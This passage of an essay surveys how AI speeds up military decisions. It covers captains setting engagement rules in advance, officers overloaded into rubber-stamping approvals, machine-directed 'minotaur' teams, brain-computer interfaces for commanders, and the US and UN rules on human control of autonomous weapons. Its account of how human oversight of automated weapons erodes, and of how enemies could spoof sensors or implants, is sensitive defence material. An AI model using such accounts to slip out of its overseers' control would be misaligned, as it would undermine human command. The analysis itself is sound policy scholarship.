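The ship's captain makes her main decisions the day before the attack. The system may fire at low-flying objects heading for the convoy if it rates them at least 90% likely to be attack drones. It must not fire at anything that broadcasts a civilian identification signal. After firing 40 interceptors, it must switch to guns and alert her, so that a wave of cheap decoys cannot empty the launchers. During the attack, it fires without her approval, but she watches and can stop it. Afterwards, she checks what it hit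 and decides whether to keep the same rules for the next wave. Because no officer approves individual shots, she is responsible for the rules.

### Dividing decisions by the time available

A commander can also use both arrangements at once and sort decisions by how long each can wait. INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, recommends that the human role change with the phase of a conflict. People would stay in the loop for decisions that commit a country or risk escalation, and on the loop when the machine must act quickly. They would be "near" the loop when they shape its goals and thresholds.

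In a foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025), the historian Lawrence Freedman explains why such a division is plausible. Missile defence requires many calculations in very little time, but the problem is narrow and there is plenty of information to work with. Other military problems involve setting priorities when resources are scarce and communications unreliable, and many of these can wait longer.

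The escort ship's decisions might divide like this:

| Time available | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Which gun fires at which drone | Software, within the captain's rules |
| Minutes | Whether a slow aircraft near the swarm is the helicopter; whether to use the last interceptors | The captain, with advice from software |
| Hours | Whether the convoy continues or turns back | The captain and the fleet commander |
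| Days | Whether to strike the place the drones came from | The government |

The captain and her superiors agree on this division before she sails. During the attack she has five minutes for two questions, while the approving officer had the same time for 40. Afterwards she reports what happened, and the slower decisions begin.

The division fails when a decision is both urgent and grave. If the unidentified aircraft turns towards the ship from three kilometres away at the drones' speed, the captain has one minute to decide instead of several, and she has to rely on whatever she wrote beforehand. The Cipher Brief argues that handing over urgent decisions will be easier in cyber defence than in combat, because fewer lives are directly at stake, and that people should stay in charge of most other defence work, including planning, intelligence analysis and logistics.

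### Centaurs and minotaurs

Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke doubt that people will be in charge of human-machine teams. They expect many teams to resemble the minotaur, a man's body with a bull's head, in that AI will direct the people. Their reason is that AI is better at planning than robots are at handling objects in cluttered places, so it may be easier to replace the officer than the soldier who carries the ammunition.

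Sparrow and Henschke point to Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to fetch and where to find it. The software also decides where everything is stored, so the workers could not find the goods without it. On a warship run the same way, people would still load weapons and service engines, while machines chose routes, ran the air defences and ranked targets. Once the software's advice is usually right, a sailor who ignores it puts the crew in danger, so sailors gradually come to treat the advice as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that Phalanx and C-RAM already work this way, since operators are unlikely to contradict these systems.

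Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that minotaurs may win battles and reduce deaths from friendly fire, and that soldiers already go into danger on the orders of superiors they did not choose. They still find something wrong in giving a machine the authority to send people to their deaths.

They also concede that the contrast is exaggerated and depends on where one draws the team's boundary. A sailor who reloads a gun on the software's instructions is part of a minotaur, but if his captain wrote the rules the software follows, she is running a centaur on the same ship. The better test is which decisions the captain still makes and whether she ever overrules the machine on important ones.

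In the U.S. Army War College's podcast discussion *AI* (2023), Scharre replied to Sparrow that he thought the minotaur was a useful warning and that people can choose which tasks to keep, including some that machines could perform but should not. Sparrow answered that the choice becomes very hard if a rival adopts AI command and it works.

In chess, the source of the centaur idea, teams of people and computers for some years beat both people and computers playing alone. But Scharre also conceded that the human partner now only hinders the computer. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who promoted such teams, has since suggested that people act as "shepherds" who pick the right AI system for each job. This would move the human role up another level.

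The rules of chess define checkmate, so a chess program does not need to choose its goal. In war, as Freedman observes, a machine can describe a route to victory but cannot decide what counts as victory. This gives people a lasting role near the top of the chain of command, but it gives little support to the claim that human-machine teams will always beat machines at the tactical level.

Minotaur teams, in which machines direct people, may be temporary. If robots learn to load guns and repair engines, navies could use machines for the physical work as well as the decisions, and most of the crew would disappear.

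### The chocolate factory

Hill and Gerras worry about what people do when a system overloads them. Their article *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* takes its title from an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they eat the chocolates they fail to wrap or hide them in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders that the belt be run faster.

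Hill and Gerras expect something similar in a fast war. Sensors and autonomous weapons create a backlog of decisions for officers to make. The officers cannot slow the pace, their colleagues are too busy to help, and military culture discourages giving up, so they improvise. They might approve decisions in batches, accept the software's recommendations without proper scrutiny, or change its settings without permission so that it shows them less detail or handles more cases on its own.

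A fleet commander who sees an officer give 40 approvals in 40 seconds may take the speed for success, but can't tell from it whether the officer is superb or has stopped looking. The commander may then send more work, and any errors will spread into other decisions that depend on those approvals.

Hill and Gerras offer no experiment showing how often officers behave like this, and much of their case rests on analogy and psychology, but their account of how approval fails under overload is still convincing. They then make the much bigger claim that lethal AI without human intervention is "probably inevitable". A commander could also respond to overload by giving people fewer decisions, or letting them make those decisions before the rush.

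Advance rules would spare the officer from approving one request after another, but a captain under attack might still be tempted to lower the required confidence level from 90% to 60%, then forget to restore it. A navy could require a second officer to confirm such changes and have the system record them. It could also treat an approval queue above a certain length as a system failure, so that the crew would have no reason to hide it.

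Other remedies try to keep people mentally involved. INSS's *Losing the Loop* argues that danger grows when human engagement weakens, not simply when autonomy increases. It proposes mandatory human checks, which help when people have time to carry them out. When they don't, the checks become routine approvals. ARI is more pessimistic and expects even a supervisor on the loop to become a rubber stamp under realistic conditions.

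White suggests requiring staffs to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind randomly chosen machine plans. This seems more promising for the quickest decisions, because staffs can do it after the battle. A study from NATO C2COE, the alliance's command-and-control centre, also emphasises knowing the systems and warns that automation can erode human skills.

The US Army is putting much of its effort into education. In *Faster Wars, Smarter Minds* (Beagle, 2025), the general in charge of its Combined Arms Center calls AI "additional intelligence" that should improve human judgement. In one pilot course, non-commissioned officers' average score on a test of data knowledge rose from 62% to 92%. That should help them question a machine's output when they have time, but the scores don't show how many outputs they can question in a minute.

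### Events nobody foresaw

A commander who decides in advance has to imagine what might happen. Suppose all 40 drones in the strait broadcast civilian identification signals. Under the captain's rules, the system must leave such aircraft alone, so it holds fire. Any sailor can see that 40 civilian aircraft do not fly in formation towards a warship, but the rules don't cover this case.

White thinks predictive systems are particularly weak here because they learn from past data, and a creative enemy will deliberately do something not in that data. Longer instructions help only against tricks that somebody has already thought of.

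The captain does have five minutes, however, and needs to change only one rule. A person on the loop can therefore be valuable even when she is far too slow to approve each shot, provided she notices the problem and has permission to act. The captain would have had only 20 seconds if the radar had first detected the drones one kilometre away.

Stopping conditions can cover some of the rest. A system can recognise that an event looks unlike anything in its tests without understanding it, and can then call for a person. However, ARI doubts that either operators or current systems can reliably spot such failures in real time. White would make restraint the automatic response to uncertainty, with defensive postures or "silent standby" as defaults. This is sensible for a system that might otherwise attack first in a crisis, but much less helpful to a ship already under drone attack, because a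 gun on standby would not stop the drones.

Even good rules may fail when two automated forces meet. White recalls the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. He fears a "flash war", in which one side's system mistakes a sensor fault for an attack and strikes first, and the other side's system responds automatically. Both systems could stay within their commanders' limits. White recommends "circuit-breakers" that alert commanders to possible deception, but a commander can install them only on her own side. If her system pauses and the enemy's does not, she has to decide within seconds whether to switch it back on.

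## The view that humans must be enhanced

The captain in the strait could correct a mistake in her own rules with five minutes to spare, but could hardly do so in 20 seconds. Human-machine teaming doesn't solve that problem, because it leaves her brain as it is. Some writers therefore argue that people can stay in command only through cognitive enhancement, which raises mental performance above a person's normal level.

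Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the general case for enhancement in a 1993 essay on the technological singularity. He wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from computers alone or from people connected to computers so closely that the two worked as one mind. He called the second route intelligence amplification and thought it might be easier than building a superhuman machine. If he was right, people could keep pace with machines by taking on their abilities.

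Christian Enemark's *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) explains why enhancement might appeal to armed forces, although Enemark rejects it. If combat becomes too fast for people, a military can hand control to machines, which may be dangerous and immoral; slow its machines down, and risk losing to a faster enemy; or make its people faster.

This is the best argument for enhancement, but it leaves out the option of deciding in advance. Enhancement is necessary only for decisions that nobody could have made beforehand and that come too quickly for an ordinary person. Such decisions exist, but nobody has shown how common they are.

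In *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a study from the research institute RAND, Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020) write that if AI pushes combat past the speed of human decisions, a brain-computer interface (BCI) may be "the only way" for people to stay involved and keep pace. Enemark quotes the phrase as a prediction, but the claim applies only if AI speeds up combat that much. The RAND study also leaves open whether a BCI would let people make meaningful decisions at such a speed.

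### What defence bodies have proposed

*Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a study by Emanuel, Walper and colleagues (2019) for a Pentagon research office, forecasts which machines soldiers might have inside their bodies by 2050. It covers artificial eyes, improved hearing, implants that control muscles with light, and a direct two-way link between brain and computer. The researchers expected all four to improve performance gradually, but only the brain link to be revolutionary, because it would let people exchange information directly with drones, weapons and each other. They thought specialists such as pilots and special forces might use implants by 2030, with wider use by 2050.

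That timetable is a problem for the argument. Lacey's cautious estimate is that general AI will arrive in 2035, so machines could outpace commanders some 15 years before most officers had the means to catch up. AI may also speed up neuroscience, but researchers would still need years to learn an implant's long-term effects on people.

RAND tested whether soldiers would want such tools in a one-day game in July 2018. Officers and technical experts chose which imagined BCI tools, if any, to use while clearing a building and responding to an ambush. They most often picked tools for making decisions with machines, controlling machines directly and improving physical performance, and they rarely picked cognitive enhancement or faster training. Binnendijk and colleagues suggest that short tactical missions may have made training seem less urgent. The game is evidence of demand, but the tools don't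 exist yet, and some players doubted that a BCI could overcome the limits of human decision time.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation*, a 2021 joint paper by British and German defence planners, calls people central to war but also "the weakest link", in a passage reposted by the blog Subrealism. According to Enemark, the paper predicts that within 30 years autonomous systems could greatly increase what one fighter can achieve, and that this will depend on better interfaces between people and machines.

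UK Strategic Command (2021) warned that falling behind rivals in human augmentation could be even more dangerous than falling behind in cyber warfare. Emanuel and colleagues found that nobody had tested the common American assumption that adversaries will have fewer scruples about enhancement, and recommended an international survey of attitudes. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 69% of American adults said brain chips for healthy people would worry them.

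Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's Central Military Commission, said that "human-machine hybrid intelligence will be the highest form of future intelligence". Kania, in *Minds at War*, explains that hybrid intelligence means blending human and machine intelligence, including through BCIs. Chinese military writers also discuss "brain-machine fusion" as a way for future commanders to keep up. They haven't settled the matter, and some researchers would automate tactical decisions but keep people in control of strategy, with AI in support.

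*Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier* (Giordano and DiEuliis, August 2025) describes a wearable system of 25 small sensors that American special forces have begun to use. The system tracks heart rate, stress, fatigue and exposure to hazards. It does not itself enhance soldiers, but Giordano and DiEuliis, who also co-wrote *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, see it as a first phase. They propose connecting it to devices that would automatically stimulate the brain or deliver drugs.

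*ICARUS' WINGS* (2025), a volume from Austria's defence academy, the Landesverteidigungsakademie, also covers genetic engineering, BCIs and drugs for soldiers. Its editor, Dengg, treats enhancement as a security problem that could form part of hybrid threats, which combine military and non-military means.

The UK Ministry of Defence states that the British-German paper is not official policy, and both American cyborg papers carry similar disclaimers. The papers show that planners take enhancement seriously, but they are weak evidence that any government will give its officers implants.

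### What each kind of enhancement would speed up

The most modest proposal is to keep people alert with drugs, as air forces have long done. According to Enemark, Britain gave its aircrews Benzedrine, an amphetamine, in the Second World War. The US Air Force authorised a similar drug in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, and later switched to modafinil.

Staying alert mainly helps with the observing and orienting steps of the decision cycle, in which a tired officer may miss a radar track or misread it. The officer in the earlier example had to check each target in three minutes to keep up with software that nominated 20 an hour. If that officer can do so when rested but needs five minutes after a night without sleep, a drug that prevented the slowdown would stop the queue from growing. But the officer would still fall behind if the software began nominating 40 an hour.

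Drugs also take time to work, so an officer would have to take one before the missile appears. To avoid this delay, Giordano and DiEuliis propose electrical stimulation that starts as soon as the sensors detect stress and falling concentration.

A BCI would speed up the link between person and machine. It could shorten observing by sending information to the brain without a screen, and shorten acting by letting a person give a command without moving a hand. The officer approving shots on the escort ship needed ten seconds for each. Suppose the officer spent three of those seconds reading the screen, six judging and one pressing the button. A perfect interface would leave only the judging. Forty approvals would then take 240 seconds instead of 400, and the officer would finish a minute before the drones arrived.

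That is a large gain, but the enemy could cancel it by sending 60 drones, which would take the officer 360 seconds. To save more time, the interface would have to shorten the judging itself. Binnendijk and colleagues suggest that AI could analyse a drone's data first and send the result straight to the relevant part of the operator's brain. That would speed up orienting, but only because the AI had done much of it. The officer would still have to decide whether to believe the result, as people do with a screen.

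The most ambitious proposal would join several minds and machines into one decision-maker. Chinese researchers write about "brain networking", which would connect commanders with each other and with their units. Kania quotes one of them, Wu Haitao, who admits that the technology is "far from mature" but expects it to help commanders catch fleeting opportunities.

Such a network would mostly shorten the delays between steps, when one person reports to another who must decide. In the earlier example, an order took three and a half minutes to pass down seven levels of command, and a network might remove nearly all of that delay. One player in the RAND game said that the leader of a unit clearing a building would "need to know who is really scared, or dead" without taking time to talk.

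The players thought direct brain-to-brain communication could transform such operations but might need more advanced technology than they expected by 2040. Sharing thoughts also would not settle disagreements, so someone would still have to choose if two officers disagreed about whether an aircraft was hostile.

### Enhanced people and everyone else

Zweibelson expects enhancement to help at first. Because unmodified people have biological limits, he thinks the next few decades will probably bring teams that combine AI with people who have genetic changes or implants. These teams could keep humans involved in decisions that would otherwise go to machines.

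If enhancement makes some people far more capable than any ordinary human, they no longer need ordinary humans in the decision cycle and have little reason to wait for them. In Zweibelson's words, they become the loop, with unmodified people under it as "wards". He thinks this is probably many decades away, if it is possible at all.

A milder version could arrive much sooner. Suppose a general with an implant can follow a battle in real time but the elected defence minister cannot. The minister may keep the legal right to give orders but learn what has happened only after the general has acted. Enhancement would then keep a human in command but weaken civilian control. To avoid this, the minister would have to accept an implant too, or the general would have to wait for the minister.

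It is also unclear how long enhanced people could keep up. Software can run on more and faster computers every year, but a person with an implant still relies on a biological brain. Zweibelson quotes Vinge himself saying that "biology doesn't have legs" and that intelligence running on other materials will eventually be more powerful. If so, enhancement would delay when people fall behind, and its value would depend on how long the delay lasted.

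### Rank, responsibility and interference

Armies usually assume that senior officers know more than their juniors, but an implant could reverse this. A lieutenant with an implant might receive data directly from a dozen drones, while her colonel hears a summary by radio. The colonel could insist on understanding each decision, which would lose the speed the implant was meant to provide, or always trust her and give up most of his control.

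Emanuel and colleagues ask how enhanced and unenhanced personnel should rank against each other, and whether an enhancement should count towards promotion. They also suggest that an implant for one specialised job could hold an officer back, because the officer might be too useful in that job to promote, or unable to receive the different implant that the next job requires.

The opposite problem is just as likely. Binnendijk and colleagues worry about the "tactical general", a senior officer who uses new technology to direct soldiers in the field. A general who could monitor soldiers' fear and fatigue might overrule the squad leader, who has spent months getting to know them. The general would get more information but have thousands of soldiers to think about. Squad leaders who expect interference may also stop using their own judgement.

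Responsibility is harder to assign when a device contributes to a decision. If an implant passes on a false identification and a soldier fires on friendly troops, Emanuel and colleagues foresee the defence "my implant made me do it". Soldiers must also refuse illegal orders, which the RAND study notes may be harder if the instruction comes from a device in their own brains.

An implant could also provide better evidence than an ordinary decision leaves, because it can record what it sent and when. An investigator might establish that the false identification arrived two seconds before the shot. But the record would not show whether the soldier doubted the identification or had a real chance to act on that doubt.

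Enemies would try to interfere with a BCI, and might jam the very weak electrical signals it detects. A shielded helmet could help, but Binnendijk and colleagues note that it might be heavy and restrict the wearer's view. An enemy who got into the device could learn about the wearer's mental state, cause distress or, in the extreme case, trigger unintended movements. Binnendijk and colleagues think triggering movements would be difficult in the near term.

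Simpler attacks might be enough. Giordano and DiEuliis warn that an enemy could falsify the health data from the sensors. If those sensors also controlled brain stimulation or drug doses, a false reading of stress could change how an officer thinks during a battle. Armies would need a way to switch such devices off, and officers would have to keep practising without them.

### Pilots and their drones

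Enemark examines how this might work for fighter pilots. "Loyal wingmen" are armed drones with AI that fly beside a crewed jet. As US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall envisaged up to five per jet, with the pilot directing them like a quarterback calling plays. Because the pilot is nearby, the radio link would be harder to jam and would avoid the few seconds' delay of a satellite connection.

But a pilot in combat may have no time to supervise five drones. If one of them wrongly includes a civilian aircraft in a list of targets, a pilot who is dodging missiles might not notice. With a BCI, the drone would send its data straight to the pilot's brain, and the pilot could cancel the attack by thought. Enemark accepts that the time saved might spare civilians.

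In *Opportunities and Implications of Brain-Computer Interface Technology* (2020), Vahle, a US Air Force major, imagines a flight in 2040 in which a pilot directs three drones through AI that decodes his intentions. The pilot left college only three weeks earlier, but an interface has uploaded years of flying experience into his brain. For the present, Vahle recommends the much more ordinary step of testing wearable sensors, brain stimulation for multitasking, and eye tracking.

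One of Enemark's two reasons for opposing BCIs for these pilots is what could happen after capture. Enemy forces may attack a pilot in combat but must not harm one they have captured and disarmed. A pilot with an implant might still be able to summon a drone strike from a cell. The captors could then argue that the pilot remained a threat, and kill the pilot or remove the implant by force. They might treat every captured pilot the same way, because they could not tell who had an implant.

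Engineers could avoid this danger by using a headset, which captors can take away. They could also reduce it by designing an implant to disconnect permanently when a pilot ejects, but the captors would have to believe that it had disconnected, and frightened soldiers may well doubt it.

Enemark's other objection, which also applies to headsets, concerns moral agency, a person's ability to make moral choices and answer for them. When a drone's data appears on a screen, the pilot can see that it comes from a machine and might be wrong. If the same data arrives directly in the brain, the pilot may stop distinguishing it from their own thoughts. The idea of "overriding" the machine would then make little sense, and the pilot would have less reason to do it even though the interface makes it faster.

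The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* raises a similar worry using the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. A neural link to the warning computer would have given him the signal sooner but might also have made it harder for him to doubt.

Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle, whom Enemark cites, argue instead that BCIs could preserve responsibility by keeping an operator in the loop to apply legal and ethical judgement. Neither side has the evidence to settle the question, but a simulator experiment could provide some. Researchers could give pilots the same drones and false targets, have half use screens and half use a BCI, and count how many mistakes each group catches. If the BCI group acts faster but fails to recognise more civilian aircraft, the result would support Enemark,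 because catching those mistakes matters more than speed.

He would instead keep requiring drones that people can control without enhancement. But he thinks the pace of this kind of warfare may exceed human limits, and that slowing the machines could conflict with the need to outpace an enemy. His advice therefore works only if air forces accept some loss of speed.

### Consent, reversal and life after service

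Soldiers cannot refuse their superiors as easily as patients can refuse a doctor. Emanuel and colleagues ask whether a military could ever compel someone to accept an enhancement that had passed the research stage. Even a voluntary scheme could pressure people. If only pilots with implants may fly with drones, and flying with drones leads to promotion, refusing an implant could end a pilot's career.

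One reply is that armed forces already require vaccinations and hard training, and send people into mortal danger. If an implant makes a pilot more likely to survive, withholding it could be the greater wrong. This argument is reasonable for a safe device with known effects, but much weaker for a new brain implant, because nobody can give informed consent to unknown long-term effects. Binnendijk and colleagues suggest an independent body outside the chain of command for objections to unethical uses, which could also help soldiers who are afraid to refuse.

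Removing an implant may not restore the brain to its earlier state. In 2019, Emanuel and colleagues reported that researchers did not know whether implanting electrodes was reversible, or how far the brain adapts to them. According to the 2020 RAND study, most implanted sensors lasted only two to five years. At that rate, a 20-year career would require four to ten implants. Emanuel's group would prefer devices that soldiers can put on and take off, but these perform less well because the skull muffles the brain's signals.

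Soldiers who leave the service can keep an artificial arm, but no government will want them to keep a working link to its weapons. Emanuel and colleagues warn that switching off an enhancement could cause depression or a sense of inferiority, which they call "post-enhancement distress syndrome". A veteran who kept an enhancement might have an unfair advantage at work, face restrictions on foreign travel, or depend on a manufacturer that no longer makes the parts.

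A government could promise lifelong care and replacement parts, and the US government is already responsible for disabilities that arise from service. Such a promise would meet the objection about medical costs, but it would not restore an ability that someone had relied on for 20 years. Recruits would therefore need to know before surgery exactly what they would lose when their service ended.

Bielefeld University's *New paper by Sebastian Sattler on ethical principles concerning human augmentation* describes nine principles for military use, including necessity, informed consent and privacy. The researchers presented them to nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about how important and appropriate the principles were. Necessity may be the hardest to satisfy, because an army has little excuse for operating on a healthy brain if a clearer display, a second officer or a better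 rule written in advance would do the same job.

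## The view that judgement matters more than speed and the pace can be limited

A fourth group of writers doubts that military decisions have to come faster. They argue that the outcome of a war depends on judgement about aims and consequences, which faster processing does not supply. They also argue that governments partly choose the pace of war, so they can keep some decisions at human speed. People who favour automation, teaming or enhancement mostly agree that decisions must speed up, but differ over how.

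Someone can accept that judgement matters more than speed and still reject the claim that the pace can be limited. A general may agree that judgement decides wars in the long run, yet believe that an army that stops to exercise it will lose before then.

### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, analyse AI as economists analyse anything that falls in price. They call it a "better, faster, and cheaper form of statistical prediction" (quoted on the website OODA Loop). Prediction here means working out something unknown from the available data, whether or not it concerns the future, so it includes identifying a vehicle in a blurred photograph.

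Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, lists four components of a decision: data about a situation, a prediction from those data, a judgement about how best to act given one's goals and values, and the action itself. Suppose a small boat approaches a naval base at night. Cameras and radar supply the data, software predicts an 85% chance that the boat carries explosives, and a gun can sink it. Somebody still has to judge how bad it would be to kill a family of fishermen, compared with losing a ship at the pier.

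When AI makes prediction easier, data and judgement become more valuable. If software lets an army assess 1,000 possible targets a day instead of ten, people must decide 100 times as often whether a target is worth striking. Good data and clear judgement may be scarce in war, since enemies hide and lie, and allies disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring uncertainty, friction inside armed forces and persistent controversy, and to make people more important.

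They don't claim that people judge well. Goldfarb and Lindsay had already called human judgement both an "organizational strength" and a "strategic liability" in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

Their account needs some updating, because AI systems now do more than label photographs. Language models can describe the likely political consequences of a strike and recommend against it. "Judgement" covers both skill at foreseeing consequences, which machines may well come to do better than people, and the authority to decide which consequences matter. Even if a machine could forecast a neighbouring government's reaction better than any diplomat, its forecast would not settle how much risk of a wider war a country should accept. The argument for keeping people involved is much safer if it depends on this authority and not on people being cleverer than machines.

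Fast prediction can also leave more time for judgement. In the earlier example, machines saved 49.5 minutes of a staff's 60-minute cycle. The commander could keep the 60-minute cycle and spend 54.5 minutes on the decision instead of 5. Whether that is wise depends on what the enemy can do in the meantime.

### Orientation and the commander's eye

James Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by contrasting the simple decision loop in most military briefings with the version John Boyd presented in 1995. In Boyd's version, orientation, the second of four steps, also shapes the other three. It draws on culture, past experience and new information, and affects what people notice, decide and do.

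Johnson thinks automation helps where the information is good and the required judgements are predictable, as in satellite navigation and some logistics. He expects it to do worse where data are sparse or an enemy has corrupted them. Nuclear war is the extreme case, because nobody has data on a nuclear exchange. Drawing on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, he adds that war is directed at a living opponent who reacts, so past patterns are a poor guide to what comes next.

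Johnson argues that keeping AI to tactical tasks will do little to contain its strategic effects. Of Johnson's claims, this is the most awkward for people who would divide decisions between humans and machines by level. For example, an AI-controlled air-defence battery might shoot down a drone near a border, exactly as its rules allow. If the drone belonged to a neutral neighbour that responded by opening its airfields to the enemy, the machine's tactical decision would have changed the war.

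He concludes that people matter more throughout the chain of command. But if any tactical decision might have strategic effects, keeping people in charge of strategic decisions would mean slowing down every tactical one, and few armies could accept that. It seems more practical to slow the decisions with the worst possible consequences, whatever their level. The battery could fire freely at drones over its own side's territory but wait for an officer's decision when the drones are near the border.

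In The Defence Horizon Journal, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry about how commanders acquire judgement in the first place. Clausewitz called war "an act of policy", a means that nobody should consider apart from its purpose. He also prized *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation at a glance. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat hold that officers develop this ability by making difficult decisions themselves, and that AI may wear it away in three ways:

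- Officers who regularly defer to the software get less practice. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.
- If every staff uses similar models, they may all miss the same deception. An allied headquarters that would once have spotted the trick now has the same blind spot.
- Designers can build political choices into the software, where commanders do not see them. A program that ranks targets has to weigh military value against civilian harm somehow, and the person who chose the weights may be a contractor.

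*Coup d'œil* is fast, so this is not simply an argument for slowness. An experienced commander may see within seconds that something is wrong, but that ability takes years to develop. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that commanders record their reasoning in prose, that staffs regularly challenge it, and that headquarters be able to work without the software. These precautions require few resources. The argument behind them is largely philosophical, and it would be stronger with a study that followed two groups of young officers for ten years, one with AI advice and one without.

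### "Could we" and "should we"

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) illustrates judgement about consequences with British targeting doctrine. Under this doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law ("could we?"), while a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead ("should we?").

Answering the legal question is hard, but it means applying established rules to a particular case. Summers points out that no fixed rule settles the policy question. A lawful strike can split a coalition, anger a third country whose support a peace settlement will need, or lose the cooperation of local people who have been supplying intelligence.

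His example is a compound in a densely populated area, where intelligence has found a senior commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths. The identification is certain and the strike is lawful. Suppose, to extend the example, that the compound belongs to the family of a local leader who is about to bring 3,000 fighters over to the coalition's side. The strike would kill one commander and might keep them in the war. The targeting software has correctly identified the man and estimated the damage, so the answer to "could we?" is yes, but it would be a mistake to decide on that basis alone.

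Better software could flag the local leader if somebody had entered the negotiations into its database, but often nobody will have, because negotiators keep such talks secret. Even with all the facts, the coalition would still have to decide how much it wanted to kill the commander.

Summers wants Western forces to redesign human oversight of AI rather than give up the technology, because he accepts that they cannot keep the present form of oversight and also work at machine speed. He says allied governments should agree which judgements people will still make before they fully integrate the software. Once a judgement is hidden inside a process, it is harder to regulate than a visible weapon is to ban.

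Answering "should we?" may take no longer than answering "could we?" if the policy adviser is in the room, but it takes much longer if it requires a call to an ally's capital. Summers's proposal therefore works only if governments are willing to let some targets escape while they make the call.

### The American directive

Governments keep people in military decisions mainly by requiring human judgement or control. None of these requirements sets a speed limit, so they slow a force down only as much as the person involved does.

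The American Directive 3000.09 sets a standard of "appropriate" human judgement and requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. According to Just Security, people who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the laws of war, safety rules and military doctrine, but need not be in constant control. The United States said in 2016 that it had deliberately left the standard vague.

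The directive covers weapons and leaves out much of the software that most concerns Goldfarb, Lindsay and Summers. It is unclear how the directive applies to AI agents that plan an operation and give the commander options. Because it is an internal policy, it can also change without a vote in Congress.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Software can do that while making nearly all the decisions, as long as a commander has authorised this.

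A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon's own new targeting doctrine warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but according to NDTV it does not provide them.

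Companies can set limits too. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful. He then sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and AP reports that Anthropic sued. A supplier's refusal can slow a government down, but probably not for long if another company will sell it a similar model.

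### The UN talks

Most of the international work has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In early September 2026, after three years of talks, a group of government experts agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128.

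An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how such rules could affect pace. It would ban the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Countries should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. People should be able to switch the weapon off in time, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without them.

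A limit on the number of attacks works much like a speed limit. If a drone system may make five attacks before a person has to renew its permission, and renewal takes ten minutes, it can make at most 30 attacks an hour, however fast its software runs. But the draft did not specify the numbers.

The group's chair said that, under the text, a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript from the last days of the talks. This is stricter than the American practice of classifying some weapons by how commanders choose to use them. The chair added that people who select a particular formation have chosen a specific group of targets. But if they specify only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which objects belong to it, the chair said the weapon still counts as autonomous.

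Software that only gives a person a list of targets does not fit this description, so the UN text would not govern most of what Summers worries about.

The July draft also leaves out a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) criticised this omission in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of commuters by the afternoon, and a weapon still following the morning's instructions might attack it.

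The final negotiations weakened the text. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting later that month, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Turkey had already recorded its view that references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

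The review conference in November could have started treaty negotiations but did not. Countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate. Support is broad, but a CCW treaty is unlikely before late 2028, and the countries that matter most for the pace of war could still refuse to join it.

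### Nuclear weapons

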